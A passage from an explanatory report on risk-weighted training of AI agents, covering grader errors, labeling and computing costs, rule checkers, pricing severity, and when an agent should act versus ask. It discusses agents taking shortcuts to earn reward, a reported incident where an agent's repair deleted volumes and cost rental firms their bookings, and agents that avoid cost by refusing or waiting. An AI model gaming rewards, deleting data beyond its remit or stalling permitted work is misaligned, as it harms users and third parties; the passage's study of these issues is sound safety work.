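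A second check on flagged runs can remove many false alarms. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does this in mathematics, using a language model to recheck answers that a rule has rejected. In our example, a second grader with the same accuracy and independent errors would confirm 81 of the 90 risky runs and about 2 of the 45 sound ones. This takes only 135 extra gradings and reduces the share of penalties that fall on sound runs from 33 to 3 percent. When 1 percent of runs contain a shortcut, the share drops from 85 to 23 percent. But real graders tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about two independent votes.

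### Labels, computing and rules

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 5 percent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 sound runs with reliable labels. Reading them at ten minutes each takes 300 hours. If 1 percent of runs contain a shortcut, a reviewer choosing runs at random would have to read about 10,000 to find 100 examples.

Expert labels can be wrong too. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong reference answers affect about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on steps in mathematical solutions. Vasudev and colleagues avoided human labeling by marking every step with the result of its run. This costs less, but it would label a shortcut that worked only by luck as a success. Their experience also suggests spending money on varied data before a larger critic, since a critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the one with 0.6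 billion.

Computing costs depend on how much the grader reads. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) estimates that one call to GPT-4 costs 1 to 10 cents and takes 1 to 10 seconds, while an ordinary reward function takes microseconds. At those prices, grading 100,000 runs would cost $1,000 to $10,000 with one call per run, or $24,000 to $240,000 with one call for each of a run's 24 steps. Newer models may be cheaper, but long records cost more to read. Replays cost even more, because measuring one risk can take thousands of simulated runs even with efficient branching.

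Rules take much less computing to apply, except where the check is slow, as in theorem proving. Li and Shi's step scores even saved computing. On the file-handling tasks, they cut the share of updates that taught the agent nothing from 65 to 8 percent. A rival method that sampled new runs to replace uninformative ones reduced that share only to 54 percent, and it generated 5.6 times as many runs as it used.

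Most of the work in using rules is writing and testing them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of correct rewordings of an answer. Rules about safe conduct are usually less clear-cut than mathematical equality, so they probably need at least as much testing. Having a language model write the rules doesn't remove this work. In another study they review, 62 percent of the program tests that models wrote rejected a correct solution.

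### Setting the price of risk

Risk-based training multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and subtracts the result from the task reward, so a developer has to express severity in the same units as the reward. If a reward of 1 represents a task worth $50 to a company, $10,000 in damage has a severity of 200, the figure used in the earlier shortcut example. The shortcut's penalty of 0.2 is then equivalent to $10.

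Severity is often little more than a guess. The table shows what happens when it is wrong by a factor of ten, for this shortcut and for deleting customers_old, where the correct severity is 1,000. Suppose freeing the disk is worth 20 and leaving the file alone scores 0.

| Severity used in training | Shortcut (safe route scores 1.0) | Search, then delete the file | Delete the file on a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
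| Ten times too low | 1.08 | 18.5 | 15 |
| Correct | 0.9 | 14 | −30 |
| Ten times too high | −0.9 | −31 | −480 |

If severity is too low, the agent takes the shortcut every time and loses 0.1 per run in true value. It still searches before deleting the file, because a search takes little effort. If severity is too high, the agent correctly avoids the shortcut but also leaves the file alone, giving up a true gain of 14. A tenfold error in severity therefore matters only where benefit and risk are fairly close, but it can do damage in either direction.

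A developer who is unsure of the severity should use the average of the possible values rather than the middle one. If the severity for the file is equally likely to be 100, 1,000 or 10,000, the average is 3,700. Searching and then deleting scores 0.5 at that severity, so it is still barely worth doing.

### When a risk is worth taking

Even an agent that always searches before deleting files will occasionally delete one that someone needs. Training it never to take that risk would mean it never clears a full disk.

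Delay can also do more harm than the action. Suppose the full disk is about to stop a hospital's booking system, at a loss of 100, and the agent can neither check the file nor reach its owner. Deleting the file is better, because its expected loss is 50. If the owner can answer but waiting adds a loss of 10, the agent should ask, since that avoids most of the 50. If the agent has already searched and found nothing, the remaining risk is only 5, which is less than the loss from waiting, so it should delete the file without asking.

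An agent can learn these distinctions only if training penalizes the harm it does by waiting or refusing as well as the harm it does by acting. *GPAgentBench-2K*, for example, counts a missed referral as a safety cost in its simulated medical cases, so an agent can't keep that cost low by doing nothing.

The case for accepting risk is weaker when one party gains and another bears the loss. A faster repair at PocketOS would have saved the company a few minutes, but the failed repair left rental firms without their customers' bookings. The severity has to include those firms' losses, and some harms are bad enough that saving time doesn't justify the risk. Dong and colleagues note that their method doesn't replace hard safeguards for irreversible or high-stakes actions, and a training penalty doesn't replace them either. A token that could manage web domains but not delete volumes would have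 stopped the April 24 deletion even if the agent had been no more cautious.
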